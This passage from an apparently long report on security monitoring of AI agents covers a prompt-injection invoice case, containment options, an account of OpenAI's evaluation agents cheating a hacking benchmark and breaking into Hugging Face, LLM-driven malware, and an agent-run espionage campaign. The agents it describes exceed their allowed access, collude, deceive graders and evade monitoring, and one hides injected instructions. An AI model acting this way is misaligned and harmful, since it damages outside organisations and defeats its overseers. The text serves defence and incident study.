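The SOC now has an artefact it can search for. It can check every inbox and agent trace for the file's hash and the Northfield address, much as it would after finding malware. The search will find copies of the same invoice, but the attacker can easily reword the paragraph and register another domain.

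### Preserving evidence and rerunning the case

A malware analyst can keep the file and examine it next month, but an agent's behaviour depends on a combination of things that may no longer exist by then. The analyst should save the model and tool versions, the model's settings, all the prompts, and the agent's memory and permissions at the time. Retrieved content matters most in this case, and the analyst needs both the original invoice and the extracted text, since a screenshot would not show the white paragraph. If copying the agent's working memory takes only seconds, the analyst should do it before anyone shuts the agent down.

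Even with all of this, a rerun may produce a different result. The model's output is partly random, the supplier may have updated the model, and a web page the agent read may have changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and a rerun is a kind of evaluation.

The analyst should therefore repeat the run many times, with and without the suspected cause. Suppose the agent tries to send the contract in 7 of 20 runs with the original invoice and in none of 20 runs with the white paragraph removed. If the paragraph made no difference, all seven attempts would fall in the first group only about once in 240 such tests. At a rate of 7 in 20, a single rerun with the original invoice would miss the behaviour 65 per cent of the time, while ten reruns would all miss it only about 1 per cent of the time.

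The reruns need a sandbox with a dummy mail server, or the agent may send the contract to Northfield again. Read-only access is not enough. Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that even fetching a web page can confirm a request or start a password reset at the other end.

### Containment options

A SOC can limit an agent in several ways, which this table lists from mild to severe.

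| Measure | Cost if the alert is false | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for some actions | Work waits for an answer | The approver agrees without reading, or the agent uses a tool that needs no approval |
| Remove a tool | Tasks that need the tool stop | The agent gets the same result with another tool |
| Revoke credentials | Every job that uses them fails | Open sessions and stored permissions keep working |
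| Pause the agent | All its work stops, perhaps halfway through a task | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs keep running |
| Cut network or model access | Other agents on the same connection may stop too | Programs that the agent has already started keep running |

Without its email tool, the invoice agent could still enter invoices, but it could also still leak a contract if it can open web pages. Heaton describes how hidden instructions can make an agent put private data into the address of the next page it requests, which delivers the data to whoever runs that site. Restricting the agent to a list of approved destinations is the better control here.

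That list is the second of four levels of network access in the NCSC's guidance, as Heaton summarises them. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only approved destinations, at level 3 only the service that runs its model, and at level 4 nothing outside the sandbox, because the model runs inside it. A SOC could use the same levels for containment, for example by moving a suspect agent from level 2 to level 3 while analysts investigate.

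Revoking credentials is essential if someone has stolen the agent's key, because pausing the agent would not stop the thief from using it. But revocation may not take effect immediately. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors, a customer-support agent checks permissions when it starts and then relies on the stored results, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can use sensitive account functions that should require a new check for each request. The SOC would also have to end the agent's open sessions and clear its stored permissions.

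Pausing an agent stops only that agent. The centre and its co-authors note that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, and these may have their own credentials. The analyst has to find the sub-agents in the record of hand-offs and stop each one. If every delegation has an expiry time, any sub-agent the analyst misses will eventually lose its permissions. Other agents may also have relied on the paused agent's results, so the analyst needs to check how they used those results.

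Cutting an agent off from its model prevents it from choosing further actions, but a script it has already started, such as one that deletes files, will keep running. Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug", and that this may require restricting network access and interrupting communication with the model as well as stopping the agent's process. At level 4 there is no outside connection to cut, so the SOC has to stop the model itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model service separate where possible, which should make it easier to cut off one without stopping the others.

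Containment doesn't work if nobody knows who may order it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier NCSC advice to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. An analyst who finds the Northfield email at two in the morning shouldn't have to wake several managers to find out whether the accounts department will accept a pause.

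### Human approval and supervision

The NCSC's August guidance, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, distinguishes three levels of human involvement. In Turner's description, a human in the loop approves actions before they happen, a human on the loop monitors the agent and can intervene, and with a human out of the loop, the agent operates without human review.

An approver who saw the recipient and the attachment and knew the supplier list would probably have stopped the Northfield email. But someone who approves hundreds of routine emails a day may stop reading them, just as Axelsson feared that security officers would start ignoring alarms. It makes sense to save approval for actions that are both unusual and hard to reverse. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests a proxy that requires manual approval only for communications outside agreed boundaries.

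Supervision works only if the supervisor has time to intervene. Suppose an agent makes one tool call a second and a person needs ten seconds to read each one. After a minute, the person has read six of the agent's 60 calls. Even the slower invoice agent took only two minutes to open the contract and send it. Delaying every outgoing email by ten minutes would give a supervisor a chance to cancel it, with little disruption to a company that pays its bills monthly.

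Operating without review suits tasks in which the worst likely mistake would do little harm. One agent can also have different levels of oversight for different actions. The invoice agent could read invoices without review, email known suppliers under supervision, and need approval to contact anyone new. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight and technical controls, with named people responsible for the agent. Turner also reports the NCSC's suggestion that organisations first run experiments in office hours, when more people can oversee them, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

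### When to contain an agent automatically

If an agent can do serious damage before a person reads the alert, the SOC has to either let software act first or accept the damage. In an NCSC statement about incidents during tests of advanced AI models, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of an attacker taking over a substation in an electricity network. The network may have only milliseconds to disconnect the substation before failures spread, but regulators' procedures take minutes at best. People can still control software that acts this quickly, but they have to decide in advance when it should act.

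If containment is automated, a false alarm disrupts real work before anyone has checked it. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can break things freely, while a SOC needs the agreement of whoever depends on the system it wants to shut down. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC has outlined a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first. The least risky actions often advise a person rather than change a system directly.

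Chismon also says that researchers still need ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. For example, blocking a seemingly unused network route is safe only if nobody uses it, and a company may not know every route its clients use. He suggests that AI might help to identify which routes are in use from traffic logs.

For a single agent, a SOC can make a rough estimate by extending the expected-loss rule. Automatic containment is worthwhile if:

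probability of harm × preventable loss > probability of no harm × cost of a false alarm

As before, suppose that a leaked contract would cost the company £20,000, and that each measure would prevent the whole loss.

| Automatic measure (invented costs) | Cost of a false alarm | Worthwhile if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the email for approval | £5 | 0.025% |
| Pause the agent for half a day | £400 | 2% |
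| Cut model access for all twenty invoice agents | £8,000 | 29% |

When the agent asks to send the email, the probability of harm is about 5 per cent, after correcting for double counting. Holding the email and pausing the agent are both worthwhile, but cutting off all twenty agents is not. Holding the email is better because it prevents the same loss as pausing the agent and costs only £5. It would have been worthwhile even two minutes earlier, when the agent had only opened the contract and the probability was about 0.05 per cent.

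To act in time, the software must score each tool call before carrying it out. A batch system like Salesforce's would be too late.

The calculation can make measures that cause little disruption look better than they are. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate raised about 10,000 false alarms. If each one held an action for approval, and each approval took a minute, people would spend about 167 hours a day on approvals. The SOC should therefore limit the number of automatic holds and count how many were justified. A person should also review severe measures within a fixed time, so that a useful agent doesn't stay switched off because everyone assumes someone else is investigating.

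### Repairing the damage and updating detection

The company can't recall the contract, but it can assume a stranger knows the prices in it and tell the supplier. It should also check what else the agent did after reading the invoice, including any payments it prepared and any notes it saved to memory. Information Security Buzz reports advice to put resilience and reversibility before efficiency until standards and security tools improve. This means building a way to undo the agent's changes before it starts work, for example by keeping old versions of every record it can change. In Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*, Josh Langley of the storage company Iron Mountain recommends keeping isolated backups that attackers can't alter and regularly testing whether they can restore the data.

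Some of the damage may be in other organisations' systems. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute identified agents that, during testing, tried to insert malicious code into an open code project. The owners of such a project can respond faster if they know whose agent it was. Turner says the NCSC encourages operators to make their agents easy to identify, for example by labelling outgoing messages with identifying information. Governments are only starting to plan for this. Professional Security quotes Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, as saying the government will now develop ways to contain incidents involving agents and support those affected.

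A closed case should also improve detection. After the Northfield verdict, the SOC can write a rule that holds any email from an invoice agent if it has a contract attached and the recipient isn't on the supplier list. The SOC should first run the rule over several months of old logs to see how many harmless emails it would have held. It should also leave the day's 64 documents out of the agent's baseline and keep the invoice as a test for every new model version. An injection that works in 7 of 20 runs will often fail, so the test needs many repeats.

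The other causes require different updates. If Northfield had been a supplier's new billing firm, the SOC should have added only that firm's domain to the agent's normal contacts. Exempting all the agent's external emails would also have prevented the false alarm, but it would have hidden the next theft. After an agent error, the operator will probably change the prompt or a tool, so the agent needs a new baseline. The SOC should keep undetermined cases out of the baseline, like days with unresolved alerts.

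## What detection caught and missed in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. According to Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and tried to cheat by getting them.

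The agents used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to run commands on its servers, then used credentials they found there to reach other systems. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so readers can compare what each security team saw and when it acted.

Hugging Face published its longer account, a timeline, on 27 July. The recovered record contains about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline's opening, which skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, or 44 per cent, took place on Saturday 11 July.

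The SOC could not have seen all of this at the time. Anzenna, a security company, points out in *The agent was cheating on a test* that the first 4,914 actions were on other organisations' computers, before the agents reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face also obtained much of the record during its response, from logs the agents had left on a hijacked outside server.

### An attack signal that paged nobody

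In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face credited AI with detecting the intrusion. A language model separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security data, and correlating several of these signals exposed the intrusion. The disclosure omits how long it took for anyone to respond.

According to the later timeline, signals came from the SIEM, software that watches running programs, and other layers, but each was ambiguous on its own. Anzenna quotes Hugging Face as saying that its AI security agents combined them into "a coherent attack signal". But the system did not raise the alert's severity or notify the on-call team, which delayed the response.

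noze reads the timeline differently and concludes that correlation was what was missing. The evidence it gives, however, is that the alert's severity stayed too low, which is a separate failure. ZenML, in *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), and trackr.live, in *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, both agree with Anzenna that the software correlated the activity but did not escalate it. So does Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, who calls it "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". Their reading also fits the disclosure of 16 July, so noze is probably wrong on this point.

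Nobody outside Hugging Face can calculate how much delay the missing page caused because, as Anzenna notes, the company doesn't say when its software connected the signals. The two companies' timelines do set a limit, since they show that someone was responding within 58 hours of the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates that leak to 04:38 on 11 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

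Much of the damage came early in that period. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday, and noze reports that by 22:43 they had administrator access to several clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services. If the signals were strong enough to trigger a page at 16:07, a responder would have had six and a half hours to prevent that access. But the page would have come too late if the software connected the signals only on Sunday.

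Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The wording suggests weekend cover was part of the problem, although the company doesn't say so. ZenML lists other changes, including critical alerts for certain kinds of behaviour and a tool that flags access tokens used from unexpected places.

Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says that Hugging Face's controls blocked numerous attempts over several days to make its servers fetch forbidden addresses, but that nobody acted on the warnings. SIEMs often classify blocked attempts as informational because the control worked. When a filter stopped the dataset software from fetching remote addresses, however, the agents had it read local files instead, which the filter didn't check. A run of blocked attempts should therefore add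 to a risk score.

### Investigating with language models

At one minute each, an analyst would need about 105 hours to read the 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face instead ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

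It first tried commercial models that run on their suppliers' computers. The work required sending them large amounts of real attack code. The suppliers' safety systems could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Anzenna identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and says they refused a large part of the work.

Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another firm. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

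The agents had split, scrambled and compressed the data they stole, and the first automated scan of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets. The investigators used GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding and recover the rest. Such results are easy to verify, since a decoded password either works or doesn't. A model's judgement that some activity was a decoy is harder to check, and Hugging Face's disclosure includes no error rate for such judgements.

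According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell leftover benchmark code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine.

### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI had far better evidence than Hugging Face because it ran the agents, knew their task and could read their reasoning. Its monitoring raised alerts about the agents on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after the second alert and shut ExploitGym down only after the third.

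The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in OpenAI's research environment left a note on Artifactory, a server from which agents could download software packages. The agent needed a missing file and asked other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and agents that were supposed to be working separately were soon exchanging messages through the server. An internal team noticed this activity, and some forbidden internet access, around 26 May, but OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

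On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator rights on the server. The next day a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines to find which services they offer. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. Although the responders knew that the agents had departed from their task, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

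OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. The reason may be that the agents were taking a hacking test, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere had an obvious innocent explanation. A baseline drawn from such tests would be full of attacks. In this environment, it would be more useful to check whether the agents had acted on anything other than their assigned target, regardless of how aggressive they were.

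Stopping that run might not have prevented the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because the intrusion came from later runs and used a different flaw in the server. But it would have given OpenAI a reason, two weeks before the first secrets leaked, to look for other agents doing the same thing.

The second alert came because the agents had overloaded the server, which stopped working late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had administrator control. The agents had held that control for nine days. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and removed the password the agents had shared. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

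Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of detection and response still didn't know it existed or why it mattered. The rebuilt server went online early on 6 July, and agents used it to reach the internet again less than 48 hours later.

OpenAI lists no alert for the next 11 days, which include the entire Hugging Face intrusion. On 13 July agents stole the key the server used to sign its credentials and made themselves administrators again, without raising an alert. The third alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, after unusual requests about accounts and permissions. In a separate run, agents using a different model had found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain control. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating this separate run.

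Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. With a few more hours, the agents might have been able to interfere with the system that had detected them.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server. Behavioural alerts had started both companies' investigations, but the companies connected the two through artefacts that each could look up.

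They could perhaps have done so earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected its data. Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's security staff made the connection when they read the 16 July disclosure. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

The dates of the alerts, and the reasons for the responses to them, rest on OpenAI's word because the outside review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. Fortune, in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents collaborated through the message board. They counted roughly 1,200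 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. Redwood Research says that they took no payment and that the investigation process was outside their scope. OpenAI's account is nonetheless unfavourable to the company. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), summarises it as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main new detector monitors the agents' tool calls and their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The company already monitored its internal coding agents this way but watched research runs less closely. It is now extending the monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools.

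OpenAI claims the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. But OpenAI tested this claim after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged in the same weeks.

An earlier page would also have achieved little if the on-call staff had again decided to let the run continue. OpenAI's new response rule addresses that decision more directly. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and to page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders who found the message board would have needed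 proof that the run was safe to continue, rather than a reason to stop it as under the old practice.

This will slow some research, because false alarms will pause useful experiments. For a test of hacking ability, the delay is probably worth it, because a paused evaluation can restart the next day, whereas OpenAI could not undo what its agents had done to another company.

The remaining changes address gaps that slowed the response in July. OpenAI is building a tool to stop all runs of a given evaluation or agent type at once, and wants runs to terminate automatically if nobody answers a page. It is also adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and deciding in advance who may pause a run, isolate a system or notify an outside victim. Several of these changes were still in development when OpenAI published its report.

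### Were existing rules enough?

Elastic, which sells security software, maintains that existing behaviour rules cover the stages of the attack. The attack itself gives this some support. After the initial break-in, the agents mostly did things that intruders have done for years, and Anzenna lists several that a simple rule could catch whatever the data contained:

- credentials that belonged to a server came into use from an outside address
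- one key enrolled devices in the company's private network 181 times
- someone created a container, a packaged program that normally runs in isolation, with full control of its host machine

noze dates the container to 19:53 on 11 July, nearly three hours before the agents became administrators of several clusters and 42 hours before the last recorded action. A rule that paged someone for this event might have limited the intrusion to a few machines.

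OpenAI's alerts support the same conclusion. They flagged a port sweep, a server failure and a burst of unusual permission requests. Ten years ago, a SOC might have watched for the same things, and detecting them doesn't require a model of how AI agents behave.

But rules are easy to match to an attack once its steps are known, and the list above doesn't show how often the same events occur in ordinary work. At Hugging Face, a storage program had permission to create containers on any machine in a cluster, so some powerful containers may have been routine. Existing rules would also have had trouble detecting the agents' communications, which ran through public websites and Hugging Face's own datasets. As noze observes, their domains have excellent reputations, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains would let the traffic through.

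Hatagale suggests a fair test: replay the recorded actions against a company's detectors and note which action first raises an alert. The company should also check whether the detectors fire on a legitimate job. Publishing both results would give a vendor much stronger evidence than a list of matching rules.

### Was correlation decisive?

Vectra AI, in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, argues that the anomalies alone "were just noise" and that correlating them caught the intrusion. Vectra sells detection software, and its article appeared before the timeline of 27 July. Hugging Face's first disclosure gives the claim some support. Each signal was ambiguous on its own, and the agents made thousands of failed attempts that could distract an analyst from the few that worked. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved stolen data out, about 0.3 per cent of the total.

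The timeline weakens the claim, because the agents carried on after a correlated signal existed. Correlation explains how Hugging Face recognised the attack, but the delay came from the next step, when the software should have rated the signal as urgent enough to wake someone. No one has shown that correlation was necessary, either. If a single rule about powerful containers would have been enough, it could have triggered an alert to staff without waiting for the other evidence.

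OpenAI had a different correlation problem. Its first two alerts came eight days apart and concerned the same server and the same evaluation. Responders investigated both, and a SIEM could have linked them by the server's name, but the people who made decisions in July didn't know what their colleagues had learned in June. A simple remedy would be for each new alert to automatically include notes on earlier cases involving the same agent or server.

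### How long detection took

The two companies' records contain several separate failures, and the delays differ according to which step went wrong.

| Event | Start | First known warning | Effective response | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents create a message board at OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 July, when OpenAI took the server offline | 54 days |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 9 days |
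| Agents regain internet access from OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Agents steal secrets from Hugging Face | 11 July | Time not published | 13 July | About 2½ days |

In the first two rows, people received an early warning, and most of the delay came after it. In the third, OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert for 11 days, and the response then took hours. A single "time to detect" figure would hide this difference, even though the two kinds of delay need very different remedies. A better detector would have helped in the third case but done almost nothing in the second.

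Hugging Face stopped the agents faster than OpenAI did, despite having less information about them, but its detection isn't necessarily better in general. An intruder harvesting credentials on a production system is conspicuous, whereas OpenAI's responders had to pick out misbehaviour among agents whose job was to attack things. The agents were also easy to notice because they overloaded one server, made thousands of failed attempts on others and, according to OpenAI, put little effort into deceiving human reviewers. A human criminal directing similar agents could tell them to work slowly and quietly, and these delays would then be a poor guide to how long detection would take.

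Published incidents are also a biased sample, because somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can publish it. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site and run a program there that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the later attack. Its account of the episode mentions no alert from either company at the time about the use of those credentials. OpenAI published that account in August, after a much larger incident led it to search its records, and it might not have searched them otherwise.

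## Detecting attackers' agents across organisations

When an agent belongs to an attacker, the SOC has no trace, task or baseline to check it against. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls this position "blind and passive", because the defender sees only the agent's effects and can't question the model. But the model's supplier may have the prompts, and other victims may have logs of the same attack.

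### Malware that gets its code from a model

In 2025, a Russian state-backed group used LAMEHUG, a program that queried a language model for commands while it ran, against Ukraine. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls it PROMPTSTEAL, the program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sent fixed prompts to an open-weight model through Hugging Face's service. The model returned Windows commands for collecting system details and copying documents. The program ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

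Malware usually contains its commands, so an analyst who obtains one copy can write a signature for them. LAMEHUG's commands don't exist until the model generates them, and the wording may differ from one victim to the next.

PROMPTFLUX is malware designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code. One version prompts Gemini for a complete rewrite every hour. If that worked, a single copy would have 24 different hashes in a day, and a SOC that updated its hash list overnight would always be looking for old versions. But Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development. The function that replaces its code was switched off, and the program showed no ability to compromise a victim's device. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite it to support their forecast that advanced signature evasion will become a default property of malware, but an unfinished program is weak evidence for that.

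Malware that relies on a model also gives defenders something new to look for. LAMEHUG's prompts and PROMPTFLUX's access key are fixed parts of the programs, and both programs have to contact a model service. A rule that flags such contact wouldn't be enough to catch LAMEHUG, which poses as an image generator, because a real one might contact a model service too. LAMEHUG then gathers the user's documents into one folder and uploads them, which is more suspicious because an image generator has no reason to do that.

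Attackers' agents may also vary their behaviour or resemble approved agents. QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that Google Threat Intelligence Group has observed in real operations, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, so some of its activity may appear in the logs under an approved program's name.

### A campaign seen by the model provider

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack as the AI provider saw it. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

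Anthropic could see the attackers' prompts, in which they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. It could also see several operations a second at peak times, work that resumed over several days, and separate attacks on many organisations at once. Claude received far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

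The attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, so checking requests one at a time would probably not have exposed them. Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say which measurement crossed a threshold or how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

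Each target could see only its own part of the attack, such as scans, logins with stolen passwords and database queries. But it had some useful evidence that Anthropic lacked, including its record of who normally uses each account. The attackers relied mostly on open-source security testing tools, which defenders can study in advance. In one example, Claude created a new user account so it could get back into a database, and an ordinary behaviour rule could flag that. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and trying them would have left failed logins in the target's logs.

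Anthropic doesn't report whether any target had noticed the intrusion before being told. The case therefore shows that a provider can detect such a campaign, but not that the targets couldn't have detected it themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude, so it would have missed any work the group did with another company's model.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise how little evidence Anthropic published. The company gave no basis for attributing the campaign to China. It said that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but didn't explain how it measured this or whether the figure counted the human work of building the attack system. The account also contains no internet addresses, domains or file hashes, so other SOCs couldn't use it to search their logs for the same attackers. Anthropic published it on 13 November, about two months after detecting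 the campaign.

Anthropic may have better evidence than it released, because it says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. It has also continued to publish. Malpedia, a malware catalogue, lists 37 of its own group labels beside a September 2026 report.

### A plan for layered detection

In their May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that no single organisation or tool will be able to detect attacking agents reliably. They want detection systems to answer six questions:

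1. Which activity comes from agents, and which do people direct?
2. Is an agent staying within its authorised limits?
3. Is its behaviour malicious?
4. What methods, models and other components does the attack use?
5. Is it an isolated incident or part of a campaign?
6. Who is responsible, and on whose authority is the agent acting?

A SOC can often judge from its own logs whether an agent is malicious, but it can rarely tell whether the same agent is attacking thirty other organisations.

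The report identifies three difficulties. The first, which is mostly a forecast, is that agents may adapt faster than defenders can describe them. The second, which has more evidence, is that attackers spread their work across several suppliers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which combining two models to produce malicious code succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for models used alone. They also cite an attack on the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and an OpenAI model.

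The third difficulty is scale. Many groups that share threat information serve one industry or country, but GTG-1002 attacked technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A sharing group for banks would have seen only a fraction of that campaign.

The proposed answer is "detection-in-depth", meaning many overlapping chances to notice an attack. Suppose an intruder must take five steps, and defenders have an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting each one. The probability of catching the intruder is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Raising the chance per step to 20 per cent brings the total to 67 per cent. If failed attempts also force the intruder to take ten steps, the total reaches 89 per cent. The gain will be smaller than this if the same blind spot affects several steps, or if the extra detectors produce more alerts than analysts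 can read.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Signal it adds | Who must act | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which agent sent a request, who operates it and what it may do | AI and cloud companies, standards bodies, governments, and operators of critical services | Several incompatible schemes |
| Automated triage | No new signal, but analysts can get through more alerts | AI companies, SOCs and researchers | Commercial products, with few independent tests |
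| Agent honeypots | Contact with a decoy, and clues about whether the visitor is an agent | Honeypot operators, researchers and funders | A handful of research deployments |
| Alert standard | Comparable details in every provider's warnings | AI industry groups, then standards bodies | Proposal only |
| Information exchange | Links between events at different organisations | AI and cloud companies, with government support | Proposal only, modelled on an exchange for fraud |

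### Identifiers, alerts and an exchange

An organisation's SOC may be unable to interpret the identity that another company gives its own agent. The proposed identifier would travel with the agent, and a registry would let outsiders check it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a hospital's agent that submits insurance claims. After a malicious prompt hijacks it, the agent starts asking the insurer for a patient's past records. The insurer sees that the agent's identifier covers only claims, so it blocks the requests, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital.

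The scheme would work well in that case because the agent belongs to an honest organisation, but an attacker who runs a model privately has no reason to register it. A missing identifier could still justify closer inspection, but only once most legitimate agents carry one. Agents that use an ordinary web browser may also have no way to present an identifier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore recommend starting with critical services, particularly healthcare and finance, where regulators could require identifiers.

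Parts of such a system already exist. Microsoft can identify and monitor agents within a customer's own systems, and Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets a website verify which organisation operates an agent. Web Bot Auth doesn't distinguish between an operator's agents, so a warning based on it might apply to all of them.

The alert standard would address the gaps in reports like Anthropic's. A provider would have to name the exact model version, describe the software that coordinated the attack, define how it measures automation and include evidence that others can search for. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an industry group write the first version, because a formal standards body may take too long.

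They also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would collect signals from AI and cloud companies and warn likely victims. It would be modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat fraud. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60 per cent of the signals it shares are new to the recipient. These figures don't measure how many frauds it has stopped, but the exchange does show that competing technology companies will share some security information.

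### Telling agents from people and scripts

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, that has no legitimate users. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that any contact with one is suspicious and that honeypots produce almost no false alarms. This is truer of a decoy inside a company's network than of one on the open internet, where automated scanners try almost every address.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to identify AI agents among the visitors to a public decoy server. The server contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore. A person could also follow them, so the researchers measured response times, assuming that a model replies faster than a human can read and type.

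By early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and found 14 possible agents. Only three passed both tests, or one for every 7 million attempts. A test that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the attempts would have raised about 21,000 false alarms. The tests would miss an agent that ignored the instructions or waited for a person's approval, and nobody knows how many agents visited the decoy undetected. Agents may have become more common since then.

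Some ordinary web agents already imitate human browser traffic. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 6 of 30 agents did this, although none of them was malicious.

Pasquini and colleagues worked on the narrower problem of identifying an agent's model and harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands. They built decoy services that offered fake passwords and keys to agents in return for naming their model and writing short texts, such as a record of a planned change.

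They call the usefulness of each request its discriminative power:

discriminative power = average difference between the responses of two agents

The difference is 0 if both agents respond in the same way and 1 if their responses never overlap. Suppose one model mentions a backup plan in 80 per cent of its change records and another does so in 30 per cent. On that detail alone, the difference is 0.5. A box that every model fills in identically scores 0, so it does not help identify the model.

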